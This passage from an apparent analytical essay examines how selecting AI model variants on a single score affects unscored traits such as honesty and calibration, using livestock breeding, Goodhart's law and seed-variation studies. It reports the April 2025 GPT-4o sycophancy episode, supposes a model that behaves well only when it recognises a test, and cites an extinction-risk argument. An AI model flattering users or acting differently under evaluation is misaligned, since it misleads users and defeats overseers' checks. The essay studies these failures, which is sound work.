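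In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs from new places or satellite images from later years. This held on several image collections and across models that differed in design, settings and length of training. Sibling variants can differ in some of these ways. They also found that the relationship was weak for some shifts, including one between tissue images from different hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) later reported real datasets on which higher accuracy on familiar data could come with lower accuracy on shifted data.

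### Evolved controllers

The results so far are correlations among finished models, but selection experiments can show whether an unscored property rises when something else is selected for. In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018) evolved small networks of logic gates that control a simulated agent. Blocks fall diagonally towards the agent, which has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. A single sensor reading is never enough to tell where a block will land, so the agent needs some memory of earlier readings.

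One measurable property of such an agent is R, the information that its internal states M carry about its environment E beyond what its sensors S currently show:

$$R = I(E:M \mid S)$$

An agent can have a high R and still perform badly, for instance if it registers a threat but doesn't react. Schossau and colleagues nevertheless report from earlier work that R rises when agents evolve on tasks that require an internal model of the environment, and that agents without such a model don't reach the best performance. Selection on performance raised R because agents needed an internal model to do these tasks well.

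Their main experiment instead multiplied an agent's fitness by one of eight measures of its network, including R, and ran each version 128 times for 10,000 generations. Five of the eight measures made the agents better at catching blocks. This is evidence that features such as R help performance, but in these runs they were part of the score.

In further runs the team selected on the measures alone. On a second task, producing an unpredictable string of bits, selecting on any of the measures did not improve performance by much. A correlated response can evidently be strong in one direction and weak in the other, because good performance may require a feature that doesn't produce it alone. The sign of the response can also depend on the task. Rewarding sparse connections helped the block-catchers but hurt the agents that produced random bits.

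### Tolerance of random weight changes

Selection under random change can also favour a property that no one scores, namely how well a model withstands the changes. Evolution strategies (ES) in effect raise the average score of a model's noisy copies, which for small noise of standard deviation s is approximately

$$E[f(\theta + s\varepsilon)] \approx f(\theta) + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

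Evolution strategies (ES) optimises the average score of noisy copies of a set of weights. At a peak, this average is lower than the score of the weights themselves, and the gap is larger when the peak is sharper. Suppose one set of weights scores 70 but its noisy copies average 62, while another scores 68 and its copies average 66. ES favours the second, whose score depends less on the exact weights.

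In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared controllers trained to make a simulated robot walk. Those trained with evolution strategies (ES) tolerated random weight changes much better than those trained with gradient-based reinforcement learning.

The corresponding result for self-copying computer programs is called "survival of the flattest". Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two competed at increasing mutation rates, the slower program won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough, because mutation damaged fewer of its offspring.

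In Price equation terms, tolerance reduces the average loss from parent to offspring, so it could protect other properties as well as the score. The strength of selection for tolerance depends on the procedure. ES counts every damaged copy in its average, whereas a team that keeps the best of ten copies discards the damaged ones, so a fragile parent is penalized less. Because fine-tuning changes weights in particular directions, tolerance of random noise may not carry over to it.

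### Selection across many tasks

Dalla Riva offers a theoretical reason why broad selection should favour models that keep track of how the world is. He starts with a set of possible world states and asks which of them a model has to tell apart in order to predict text. In some contexts the next word depends on the state. If the model's internal code X merges two states, its best prediction there is a blend of the two correct ones. The lowest loss that any code allows is therefore

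$$L = H(Y \mid C, W) + I(Y; W \mid C, X)$$

where Y is the next word, C the context and W the true state. The first term is uncertainty that no model can remove. The second is the cost of merging, and it falls to zero only when the code merges no states that the training contexts tell apart.

For example, suppose two states are equally likely, and in some context the next word is "yes" with a probability of 90% in one state and 10% in the other, and "no" otherwise. A model that separates the states has an average loss of 0.47 bits in that context. A model that merges them must give each word a probability of 50%, so its average loss is 1 bit, which is 0.53 bits higher.

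Breadth matters because losing a distinction hurts performance only if some task depends on it. Dalla Riva cites work on the evolution of perception in which selection on a single task generally favoured codes that misrepresent the world, and simulations in which selection on many tasks reversed this. If the context in the example makes up a thousandth of the training text, merging the states increases prediction loss by about 0.0005 bits per word, and he predicts that pressure towards simpler codes will remove such low-value distinctions first. He also predicts errors when users need a distinction that training never required.

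The argument therefore supports selection on a broad set of tasks much more than selection on one narrow score. A mathematics test does not reward a model for distinguishing a polite refusal from a rude one. The model may have learned this distinction from its original training text, but further rounds of selection on mathematics do not favor models that keep it. The theorem also describes the best possible code but does not show that training or selection will find it. Dalla Riva's experiments used very small models and text from translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*.

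### From varied models to siblings

The main objection to this view is that the general factor comes from comparing very different models, whereas developers usually select among near-copies. Epoch AI itself warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank the later model higher.

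Three researchers have estimated how much of the pattern remains after removing the effect of release date or model size. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles.

| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
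| Kearns | Number of weights | Mean correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The correlations shrink, but most of the pattern remains. Zhu's estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the fall that runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. He also points out that later models are better, so adjusting for date removes real differences in ability along with any artefact.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for size. In his preferred analysis, which includes size as a variable, three factors replace the dominant one and account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But that analysis also transforms the scores to adjust for guessing and ceilings. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the three factors had almost the same shares, so the transformation may explain the change better than size does.

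When Krakauer subtracted the first component, the general factor, from scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Most of this comes from the subtraction itself, not from a trade-off between abilities. What is left of the scores has to cancel out, so five equally correlated benchmarks would have remaining correlations of −0.25 even with no trade-off among them. The correlation of −0.80 between GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and the science questions of GPQA is too large to explain this way, although it comes from only 19 models.

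Even after these adjustments, the models differ in more ways than siblings do, because models of equal size or age can still have different training data, designs and amounts of developer effort. The effect of selection on other skills depends on how much of the variation between siblings is shared across skills and how much is specific to one. If shared differences account for 0.79 of the variance on each of two benchmarks and specific differences for 0.21, the benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79. If both kinds of variance are a hundred times smaller among siblings, the correlation is unchanged. If the shared variance is a thousand times smaller and the specific variance only ten times smaller, the correlation falls to about 0.04, below the 0.09 at which selection offset the loss in transmission in the twenty-round illustration.

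The shared part probably shrinks more, since siblings start from the same weights and usually learn from the same data, which are two of the most likely sources of a general difference. The view still has some support, because siblings can also differ in learning rate or stopping point, and a badly chosen learning rate tends to harm every skill at once. Selection among such variants would mostly remove the runs that went wrong. Among seeds of a recipe that already works, the shared causes vary much less, and the correlation has to be measured among the siblings themselves.

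## The view that selection on one score damages what it omits

The score and an unscored property may also be negatively correlated among siblings, in which case selecting on the score lowers the property. Animal breeders have looked for such correlations for much longer than AI developers have, and have often found them between an animal's productivity and its health or fertility.

### The livestock record

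Breeders have greatly improved the traits they select. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* (Douhard, Douhard and colleagues, 2021) reports that the growth rate of chickens rose almost fivefold in less than fifty years, and that the annual milk yield of dairy cows has risen by about 140 kg every year since the 1970s. It also describes at least three decades of side effects on health and fertility.

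One side effect of breeding dairy cows for milk yield is mastitis, an udder inflammation usually caused by infection. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (Rauw, 2012) cites three reviews that found average genetic correlations of 0.30, 0.38 and 0.43 between milk yield and mastitis. In one experiment, four generations of breeding for high or low milk production produced a 3.1% genetic difference in clinical mastitis between the two groups.

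Suppose an unscored property of a model had a correlation of −0.38 with the real quality the score is meant to measure. If the score's reliability were one half, keeping the best of ten variants would lower the property by about 0.41 standard deviations per round, four times the loss in transmission assumed in the twenty-round illustration.

*Unintended consequences of selection for increased production* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) reports that fertility has declined most in dairy cattle, where breeders concentrated on milk, fat and protein. In pigs, reproductive failure contributes to more than half of the unplanned culling of sows after their first litter. Lameness is a problem in both species. *Problems with Congestive Heart Failure and Lameness That Have Increased* (2024) suggests that cattle now become heavy so young that their hearts and feet suffer.

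Some of this damage comes instead from breeding from too few parents. Artificial insemination let breeders use a few outstanding sires widely, which increased inbreeding and spread the genetic defects those sires carried. A lineage of models with a single parent per round has a similar weakness, since any defect in the winner passes to all its offspring, whether or not the defect helped it win.

The clearest evidence comes from poultry, because researchers have bred lines specifically to compare them. *Trade-off between growth and immune function* (van der Most, de Jong and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments that selected birds either for body mass or for some aspect of immunity. Selection for growth lowered immune function by 0.8 standard deviations. Selection for immunity had mixed effects on growth that averaged close to zero, but individual results can lie far from that average. In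 one experiment that Rauw cites, chickens selected for a strong antibody response were 20% lighter after 20 generations than those selected for a weak one, and matured 30 days later.

Selection can also change behaviour. Mice bred to attack quickly also built more nests, and mice bred to build more nests were more aggressive. In *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, Rauw, Johnson and colleagues (2017) hypothesise that breeding for efficient production favours docile, inactive animals because they use less energy on things other than production.

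### The resource-allocation theory

The usual explanation for these losses is that an animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, and what goes into growth or milk can't be used to fight infection, repair tissue or reproduce. Natural selection tends to balance these uses, because an animal that puts too little into any of them leaves fewer offspring. A breeder who selects on milk alone favours cows that put more of their resources into milk and less into the other functions.

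Immune defence uses enough energy for this to be plausible. Rauw reports that a fever raises an animal's energy use by 7–15% for each degree Celsius. In house sparrows, an injection that activated the immune system raised the resting metabolic rate by 29%.

A limited supply does not guarantee a negative correlation, however. Douhard and colleagues describe the Y model, which separates how much energy an animal takes in from how it divides that energy. Let A be the intake and p the share that goes to production, which leaves (1 − p)A for maintenance. If A and p vary independently and only slightly, then

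$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{production},\text{maintenance}) \approx \bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\,\mathrm{Var}(A) - \bar{A}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Animals that take in more energy have more for both uses, which raises the covariance between them, while differences in the share that goes to production lower it. If animals put half of their energy into production on average and the standard deviation of intake is 10% of its mean, the covariance turns negative once the standard deviation of the share exceeds 5 percentage points.

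The same reasoning could explain why benchmark scores rise together across the industry even if there are trade-offs among sibling models. A model's training budget corresponds to an animal's intake, and it varies greatly between developers but not between siblings.

Douhard and colleagues doubt the energy explanation even for livestock, because farm animals usually have plenty of feed. They looked for two effects that this explanation predicts. The first is that more productive breeds and lines spend a smaller share of their energy on maintenance, but they found little support for this. The second is that animals bred to need less feed for the same output have worse health or worse later reproduction. These animals generally did spend less on maintenance, but their survival and later reproduction did not suffer.

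The unfavourable correlations are therefore better established than their cause. The cause affects whether breeders can avoid the damage. They can't remove a fixed energy budget, but if something else links the traits, they may be able to find animals in which that link is weaker. Van der Most and colleagues think breeders may be able to increase growth without losing immune function, because immunity appears to use few resources relative to growth.

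### How the same thing could happen in models

A model has a fixed number of weights, and if it is already using all of them well, it can learn something new only by losing something else. It is hard to tell how close a particular model is to this limit, and a large model may have capacity to spare. A limit on training data is easier to see. If a team has room for 10,000 fine-tuning examples and replaces examples of refusals with mathematics problems, the resulting variant will probably score higher on mathematics and may refuse less reliably.

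*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a formal version of this concern by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic when the AI uses its resources optimally for that goal. A system with resources to spare might leave the omitted preferences alone, but one that uses every resource for its goal has nothing left for them.

Damage can also occur without any shortage, because the same weights affect many behaviours. For example, training a model to always give a final answer might make it more likely to comply with a request it should refuse. Similarly, a single gene can affect several traits, which Rauw mentions as one possible reason why high-yielding cows get more mastitis.

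A score can also reward behaviour that users would reject. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each and no penalty for wrong answers. Two model variants can each answer 60 questions correctly without guessing. The one that responds "I don't know" to the rest scores 60, while the one that guesses scores about 70. A team that selects on this test will keep the one that guesses. The trade-off comes from how the test is marked, so larger models or more training data would not remove it, but a penalty for wrong answers would.

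### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The guessing example is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A common modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can happen into four types.

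In the regressional form, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests, because height is only loosely related to skill. Score reliability describes this effect, which is the easiest form to correct for.

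In the extremal form, selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer replies might be more useful among those of ordinary length, but that is little evidence about replies that run to fifty pages. *Embedded Agency* considers this form harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

The causal form occurs when controlling the measure breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives reply length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, may learn to reward length. Selecting on its ratings then produces longer answers that are no better.

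In the adversarial form, an agent with different goals causes the breakdown. One example would be a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this from the models of its time, but considered it entirely plausible that later systems would be capable of it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for unscored properties because noise in the score makes the gain smaller than expected but doesn't make anything else worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a related distinction between a weak version of the law and a strong one, in which the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

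### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used model is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses put pleasing users ahead of honesty or the users' interests. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. For each, staff often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial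 alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model then went through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A/B tests gave a small group of users the new model and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update. Experts also tested the model by hand, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

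No evaluation in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but its ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against a few testers' impressions. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

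The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tested those on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

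OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. If they are right, staff had already identified sycophancy as a problem but had no test result to weigh against the usage figures.

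OpenAI went back one version, to the March release, but this did not fully solve the problem. Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Undesirable changes in a lineage may go unnoticed for several rounds, and undoing them by returning to an earlier version means giving up everything gained since.

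In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it committed to adding sycophancy evaluations, giving more importance to hands-on testing, and trying an optional early-access phase for some releases. It also committed to treating problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

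GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating than its predecessor. Some users found it cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The incentive to select for user approval evidently remained after the release process changed.

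This case shows that a score can favour a behaviour its designers had explicitly discouraged. It is weaker evidence about the size of the selection effect. The thumbs-up signal changed the model through training, while the evaluations and A/B tests were used to choose among the trained versions. OpenAI has not published how sycophantic the rejected versions were, so HH may have been chosen partly because it flattered users more than the others, or all the versions may have been equally sycophantic.

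### The reply from breeding: a selection index

Many animal breeders would say that the damage comes from an incomplete goal, and that the remedy is to select on several traits at once. A selection index combines measurements of several traits into one number for ranking animals. The breeder first decides how much a unit of improvement in each trait is worth. An animal's total merit, H, is the sum of its real values, t, multiplied by these worths, v:

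$$H = v_1 t_1 + v_2 t_2 + \dots$$

The breeder can't observe the real values, only measurements x that contain noise. The index, I, therefore gives each measurement its own weight, b, chosen so that I predicts H as closely as possible:

$$I = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{v}$$

P contains the variances and covariances of the measurements, and C contains those of the real values. This assumes that the measurement errors are unrelated to the real values and to each other. A noisy measurement gets less weight, and a trait can get more weight if it helps predict another.

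In this example, the real values of mathematics ability and an unscored property, y, have a correlation of −0.4. Tests of both have a reliability of 0.5, and the team keeps the variant with the best mathematics score out of ten. The table gives the expected change from one round of selection, in standard deviations of each real value.

| Selection rule | Mathematics | y |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score only | +1.09 | −0.44 |
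| Index that values both equally | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Index that holds y constant | +0.91 | 0 |

Holding y constant reduces the gain in mathematics by only about a sixth, even though the two are negatively correlated. The index does this by giving higher scores to variants that improved at mathematics without losing y. The reduction is larger when the team measures y less reliably, and is about a third when the test of y has a reliability of 0.1.

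Actual breeding programmes face the same choice. In *Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken*, Miyumo, Wasike and colleagues (2024) used data from 3,360 birds to simulate several selection indices for Kenyan chickens. For birds kept for both meat and eggs, the index aimed only at production had the largest predicted economic gain, US$49.83, but it worsened feed efficiency and antibody response. That figure leaves out the cost of these losses because it counts only the traits in the breeding goal. Adding antibody response or feed efficiency to the goal reduced the calculated gain and slowed progress towards the production targets. The slowdown from a broader index can be small, though. In an earlier Tanzanian study that Miyumo and colleagues cite, including antibody response reduced the gains in egg number and egg weight by less than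 3% each.

The results for dairy fertility are less certain than the theory suggests. Breeding goals now include several of the traits that deteriorated, but Douhard and colleagues say it remains unclear whether these traits get enough weight to make up for the decline in health, survival or fertility. Van Marle-Köster and Visser expect that reversing the earlier damage will take time. One reason is that an animal's surroundings strongly affect its fertility, so the trait has a low heritability and responds slowly to selection even when breeders give it a large weight.

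### Removing the correlation from the score

Another approach is to change the selected trait so that it no longer varies with production. *Optimisation of selection for methane mitigation by integrating production traits* (Nguyen, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues, 2026) examines how to breed beef cattle that emit less methane. Cattle that eat and grow more also tend to produce more methane, so selecting for low methane alone would favour smaller, slower-growing animals.

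Nguyen and colleagues estimated the part of an animal's genetic value for methane that could be predicted from its production traits, and subtracted it. The remainder, called residual methane, is low if the animal emits less than expected for its production. If breeders kept the best 10% of animals, the most effective plan for reducing methane would cut emissions by 23% per generation but slow daily growth by 14%. Selection on residual methane would cut emissions by 15%, and the researchers designed it to avoid the losses in growth and carcass weight.

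These are forecasts from the records of 359 steers, not the results of a breeding programme. A developer could do something similar by selecting on the part of a mathematics score that refusal rates don't predict. This would protect refusals, but it wouldn't protect calibration unless the developer also measured calibration and adjusted for it.

### Properties that nobody measures

A team can't give weight in an index to a property it hasn't measured, because it would have neither a value for each variant nor an estimate of how the property varies with other properties. Even if OpenAI had valued honesty above everything else in April 2025, it would have had no sycophancy result to include. The launch-blocking rule it adopted afterwards has the same limit, because it can only stop a model for a problem that someone has detected.

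A broader index may still indirectly help a property it omits. Van Marle-Köster and Visser note that selecting cows for resistance to mastitis should also improve their resistance to other diseases. A safety test might likewise protect related behaviour that it doesn't cover. But a developer has to measure that behaviour at least once to know whether it does, and the correlation between the test score and the behaviour may change in later rounds of selection.

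Breeders have tended to select on traits that are easy to record. Growth is easy to measure and fairly heritable, so it increased quickly, while health and welfare traits were harder to record and got less attention. Problems that breeders were not tracking can also appear. Douhard and colleagues mention that abnormal breast meat has become more common in fast-growing chickens, and breeders could add it to their goals only after it had appeared.

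## The view that unscored properties are left to chance

The score may also be almost unrelated to an unscored property, such as honesty or calibration, among sibling variants. Choosing the variant with the best mathematics score then affects that property much as a random choice would, and the property drifts over many rounds.

Most of the evidence comes from retraining. Researchers repeat a training run with only the random seed changed, check that the resulting models have nearly equal scores, and test them on something the score does not measure.

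### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on other data, and the developer gets one of them more or less by accident.

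One of the paper's examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that an infection lasts. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can only be used to estimate that difference. A one-day infection with β = 1.3 and a ten-day infection with β = 0.4 both grow at 0.3 per day, and both fit the early data. But under the standard equations, the one-day infection peaks with about 3% of the population ill, and the ten-day infection with about 40%. The forecast depends on the fitting procedure's starting values.

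D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a real conflict between the score and good behaviour. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Because the ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, a model that ignored it would have scored lower, so we should expect every well-trained copy to rely on it. If copies with equal scores differ in a fault, a model can reach that score without the fault. Retraining with new seeds is therefore one way to tell whether a fault comes from such a conflict or from chance.

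The team applied this test to several kinds of model, including ResNet-50, an image classifier. It trained 50 copies on ImageNet. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on pixelated or otherwise damaged images. With 50 copies, though, a correlation of 0.2 could easily go undetected.

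Calibration varied too. The team trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on images from the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on images from a fifth type.

If the score does not determine a behaviour, a developer may be able to correct it without lowering the score. D'Amour and colleagues found an example in a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Copies of the model differed in how much they relied on the time of day when staff recorded the data, which may not mean the same thing in another hospital. A version trained without the time of day predicted kidney injury equally well on the original test.

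### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known seed study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier added on top.

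Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual held-out examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs with the same words in a different order. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will wrongly label the second sentence as implied by the first. The copies' accuracy on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

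The copies were, however, reasonably consistent on five of the second test's six main categories of sentence pairs. The large differences appeared where the training data did little to favor using word order over counting shared words.

The two kinds of copy also seem to lie in different regions of weight space. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who divided the 100 copies into those that handled word order and those that did not. This was essentially the same as dividing them by basin, a region of low-loss weights separated from other such regions by higher loss. If small weight changes rarely move a model from one basin to another, a lineage could keep an accidental feature of its founder for many rounds.

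D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining. They pretrained a larger BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. On a task that asks which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The models varied much more in how strongly their gender associations for occupations correlated with the actual share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy.

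The team separately fine-tuned the five pretrained models 20 times each to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It then gave these 100 models twelve harder tests of the same skill, with changes such as misspellings and irrelevant phrases. The rank correlation between the ordinary score and the score on each harder test ranged from −0.07 to 0.43, averaging about 0.14. Three of the twelve correlations were clearly above zero and none was clearly below.

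If a team kept the model with the best ordinary score out of ten, its result on the harder test would rise on average by about 0.66 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.43, and by about 0.22 at a correlation of 0.14. The smaller gain is well below the chance variation in a single round, which is about one standard deviation. The harder tests are closer to the ordinary score than tests of honesty or refusals would be, so these figures may overstate how much selection improves those properties.

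### Selection and demographic groups

A choice between models with equal scores can decide which patients a medical system fails. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) trained 50 copies of a network that detects signs of disease in chest X-rays, changing only the order of the training images. They scored each copy by AUC, the probability that the copy rates a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Across all the conditions they examined, AUC varied by at most 0.023 between copies.

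They then compared the share of true cases that each copy detected in men and in women. For one condition, the gap between the sexes varied by as much as 22.6 percentage points from copy to copy. Some of this variation may be noise, because the analysis included conditions with little more than 50 test examples for each sex, where a few borderline patients can shift the gap by several points.

Forde and colleagues argue that the measure used to compare models is itself a source of unfairness. They adapt an example from an earlier survey, which asked people to choose the fairest of three invented skin-cancer detectors.

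| Detector | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| B | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| C | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Most people chose A. If the disease were breast cancer, B might be better, because most patients are women. With 99 women for every man, A would be right for 89.1% of patients and B for 90.0%. Even this comparison doesn't separate missed cancers from false alarms, and missing a cancer is usually much worse.

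Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in a speech recogniser built on a language model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they fine-tuned it from the same released weights with six different seeds. On recordings similar to the training data, the share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points. The seed with the fewest errors on the first set had the most on Common Voice, but this would happen one time in six if the two results were unrelated, so it is no evidence of a trade-off.

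The researchers also varied how strongly the system compresses audio before passing it to the language model. In a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3%. For gaps by gender and age, compression, which is a design decision rather than a matter of chance, accounted for about 90% of the variation.

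Ginjala and colleagues checked that these were real differences between models. When they enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the sampling error of the gap fell ninefold, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. The accent gap mostly followed overall accuracy, so it might only mean that some seeds were worse at everything outside the training data. The ethnicity gap kept 81% of its variation between seeds after an adjustment for accuracy.

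### How much a lucky seed gains

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Choosing the best seed therefore raised the score by 0.8 points over an average run. That seed was the top of an ordinary distribution, although Picard describes the extremes as outliers. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the best of 10,000 runs at about 90.9%.

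With larger pretrained networks and 50 seeds, the best and worst seeds differed by about half a point. Picard notes that researchers would treat either difference as a real improvement. He also suggests that publishing works as an unplanned search over seeds, because researchers try many variations and reviewers prefer the best results.

Even these small gains may not carry over to new examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller of the two standard BERT models 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of seeds that scored best on one set of examples were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that real differences between the models would produce a standard deviation of only 0.21. On that estimate, the score's reliability, meaning the share of its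 variance that comes from real differences, is about 7% (0.21²/0.80²).

With a reliability that low, almost none of the top seed's apparent lead lasts into later use. A developer who keeps that seed still gets its unscored properties, and so gives up control of them for very little gain.

### Neural Thickets

Variants need not come from new training runs. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made them by adding random noise to every weight of a pretrained model, without any further training. They define solution density as the probability that such a copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

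$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ \ge\ s(\theta)+m\big]$$

Here s is the score on one task, θ is the original weights, and ε is the noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.005 in these experiments. With m = 0, the density is the share of copies that match or beat the original. The researchers tested 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models. The share rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a number puzzle, between the model with 0.5 billion weights and the one with 32 billion.

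If noise had no average effect on a model's ability and only changed a few answers at random, roughly half the copies would match or beat the original. Much of the rise in these percentages could therefore mean that noise no longer damages large models. But the share of copies that gained at least five percentage points also rose with model size, so some copies did score noticeably better.

To find out whether the same copies were good at everything, Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They call their measure of disagreement between the rankings spectral discordance:

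$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j\neq k} C_{jk}$$

M is the number of tasks, and C is the correlation between the copies' percentile ranks on two of them. Discordance is therefore 1 minus the average correlation. It equals 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the correlations average zero. If the average is negative, discordance exceeds 1, with a maximum of 7/6 for seven tasks. Discordance rose steadily with model size, so a copy's rank on one task became less predictive of its rank on the others.

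Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists, which improve on one task and get worse on others. Some clearly were, such as a group that did well at mathematics and badly at chemistry. But a discordance near 1 implies only that the best copy at mathematics will on average be an ordinary copy at chemistry. An ordinary copy may be better or worse than the original, so high discordance doesn't by itself show a trade-off. Noise in the tests also increases discordance by weakening the measured correlations. If every test had a reliability of one half, a true discordance of 0.4 would appear as 0.7.

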